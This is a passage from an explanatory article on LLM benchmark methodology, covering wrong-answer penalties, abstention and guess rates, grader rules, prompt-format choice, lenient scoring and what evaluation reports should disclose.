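P gives almost ten times as many wrong answers as Q but also 200 more correct ones, so they nearly tie on the benchmark's main score, which subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point instead, partly because a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. P would then lead by 48.2 to 38.8. Artificial Analysis reports the net score, accuracy and hallucination rate separately, so readers can see such differences.

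The guess rate also depends on whether, and how strongly, the prompt invites the model to abstain. The prompt asks for "JUST the answer (no explanation)" but also invites the model to say when it doesn't know. If the prompt required an answer and the models complied, both rates would be close to 100%. A stronger invitation would probably lower them, as a strongly worded clause did in the study by Madhusudhan and colleagues. The 59% and 4% therefore apply only to this invitation and can't be compared with a guess rate from a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining.

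The grader's rules also affect the hallucination rate. One of the grader's examples is an "I don't know" reply that gives two possible names for the person who proposed a thought experiment, one of them correct. The grader must mark this reply as not attempted, so a model that hedges its guesses can have a lower hallucination rate than one that states the same guesses plainly. Empty replies are also marked as not attempted, so a model that ran out of tokens before answering could appear to have abstained.

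Comparisons also depend on the version of the benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.1, adopted in October 2026, halved the question set to 3,000, removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the questions then changed, the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

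### One prompt, the best prompt or an average?

Models X and Y from the first example show how much depends on the rule for choosing a prompt.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag for both | 72 | 70 | X by 2 |
| Plain text for both | 68 | 71 | Y by 3 |
| Each model's better format | 72 | 71 | X by 1 |
| Average of the two formats | 70 | 70.5 | Y by 0.5 |

Using the same prompt for every model takes little effort, is easy to reproduce, and prevents evaluators from tuning the prompt to a model they favor. But the prompt can still suit some models better than others. Artificial Analysis says it tested alternatives to its multiple-choice prompt and considers the one it chose clearer and therefore fairer. Clarity is a sensible criterion, but readers would need each model's results under the alternatives to see whether the choice favored some models.

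Using each model's best prompt is better for measuring what models can do at their best, but the evaluator has to put equal effort into finding a prompt for every model and then score the chosen prompts on new questions. A developer who tries 50 prompts on its own model and one on a rival's will probably find a lead even if the models are equally good. For agents, Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the limits of what they can do. It warns that customizing the setup for each model risks tuning to the benchmark.

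An average over several prompts depends less on any one prompt, but the evaluator still has to decide which prompts to include. Three versions of a JSON prompt and one plain-text prompt would give a different average from one JSON prompt and three versions of a plain-text prompt. Running every question under every prompt also multiplies the computation required. The evaluator can instead assign each question one prompt at random, with the same assignment for all models. This estimates the average from a single run, but gives little information about how each prompt performs.

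Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores from the worst format to the best. To find these two formats without fully testing every one, their program tests formats on small batches of questions and keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. It draws a random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on another batch and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats are therefore tested most. Half of the testing goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, searching 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

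The best compromise for a public ranking is probably to give every model the same prompt and check the results with a few variants of it. If two models swap places between variants, the evaluator should report that neither has a clear lead. Someone choosing a model for a product should test models in the format the product will use, regardless of the public ranking.

### Is following the format part of the test?

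Some benchmarks test format-following directly. IFBench measures whether a model obeys precise instructions about counting, formatting and editing sentences, so a reply in the wrong format fails at the skill being tested. Artificial Analysis still uses a loose scoring mode for IFBench, which also checks the reply with its first or last line removed and with asterisks removed.

GPQA Diamond is meant to test scientific knowledge and reasoning, and a model that writes the right option in the wrong place still shows that ability. Lenient scoring counts such an answer as correct. Someone whose program needs an exact format will care more about the strict score, so evaluators should report both scores from the same replies.

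Evaluators can also design the task so that formatting interferes less. In the first version of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis used one call to solve the problem and another to put the answer into code for grading. In the second version, the model submits a form with its derivation and its answer in separate fields. A missing answer scores zero even if the model used up its output on reasoning, so the score still depends partly on whether the model can finish within the limits.

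### What a report should state

A reader can judge whether two scores are comparable if both reports include:

- the full prompt, with any system message, worked examples and schema, including the order of the fields
- the versions of the model and the benchmark, the company hosting the model, the temperature and the thinking setting
- the token limit, whether it includes thinking, and how many replies reached it
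- the parser's code, or the name and full prompt of the model that graded the replies
- the number of unparsed replies, empty replies and failed requests, and how each affected the score
- the number of correct, partially correct, wrong and abstained replies, from which readers can calculate accuracy, attempted accuracy and guess rates
- the score under each prompt variant, the number of variants tried, and the result of running one variant twice.

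Results for each question would also allow a paired test between models or prompts.

A report can include most of this information in a few lines. In an invented example, model X was given 200 questions with the tag prompt and produced 144 correct answers, 38 wrong answers, 14 abstentions and four unparsed replies, which were counted as wrong. Two of the unparsed replies had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. A second run with the same prompt scored 71.5%, and the plain-text variant scored 68%.
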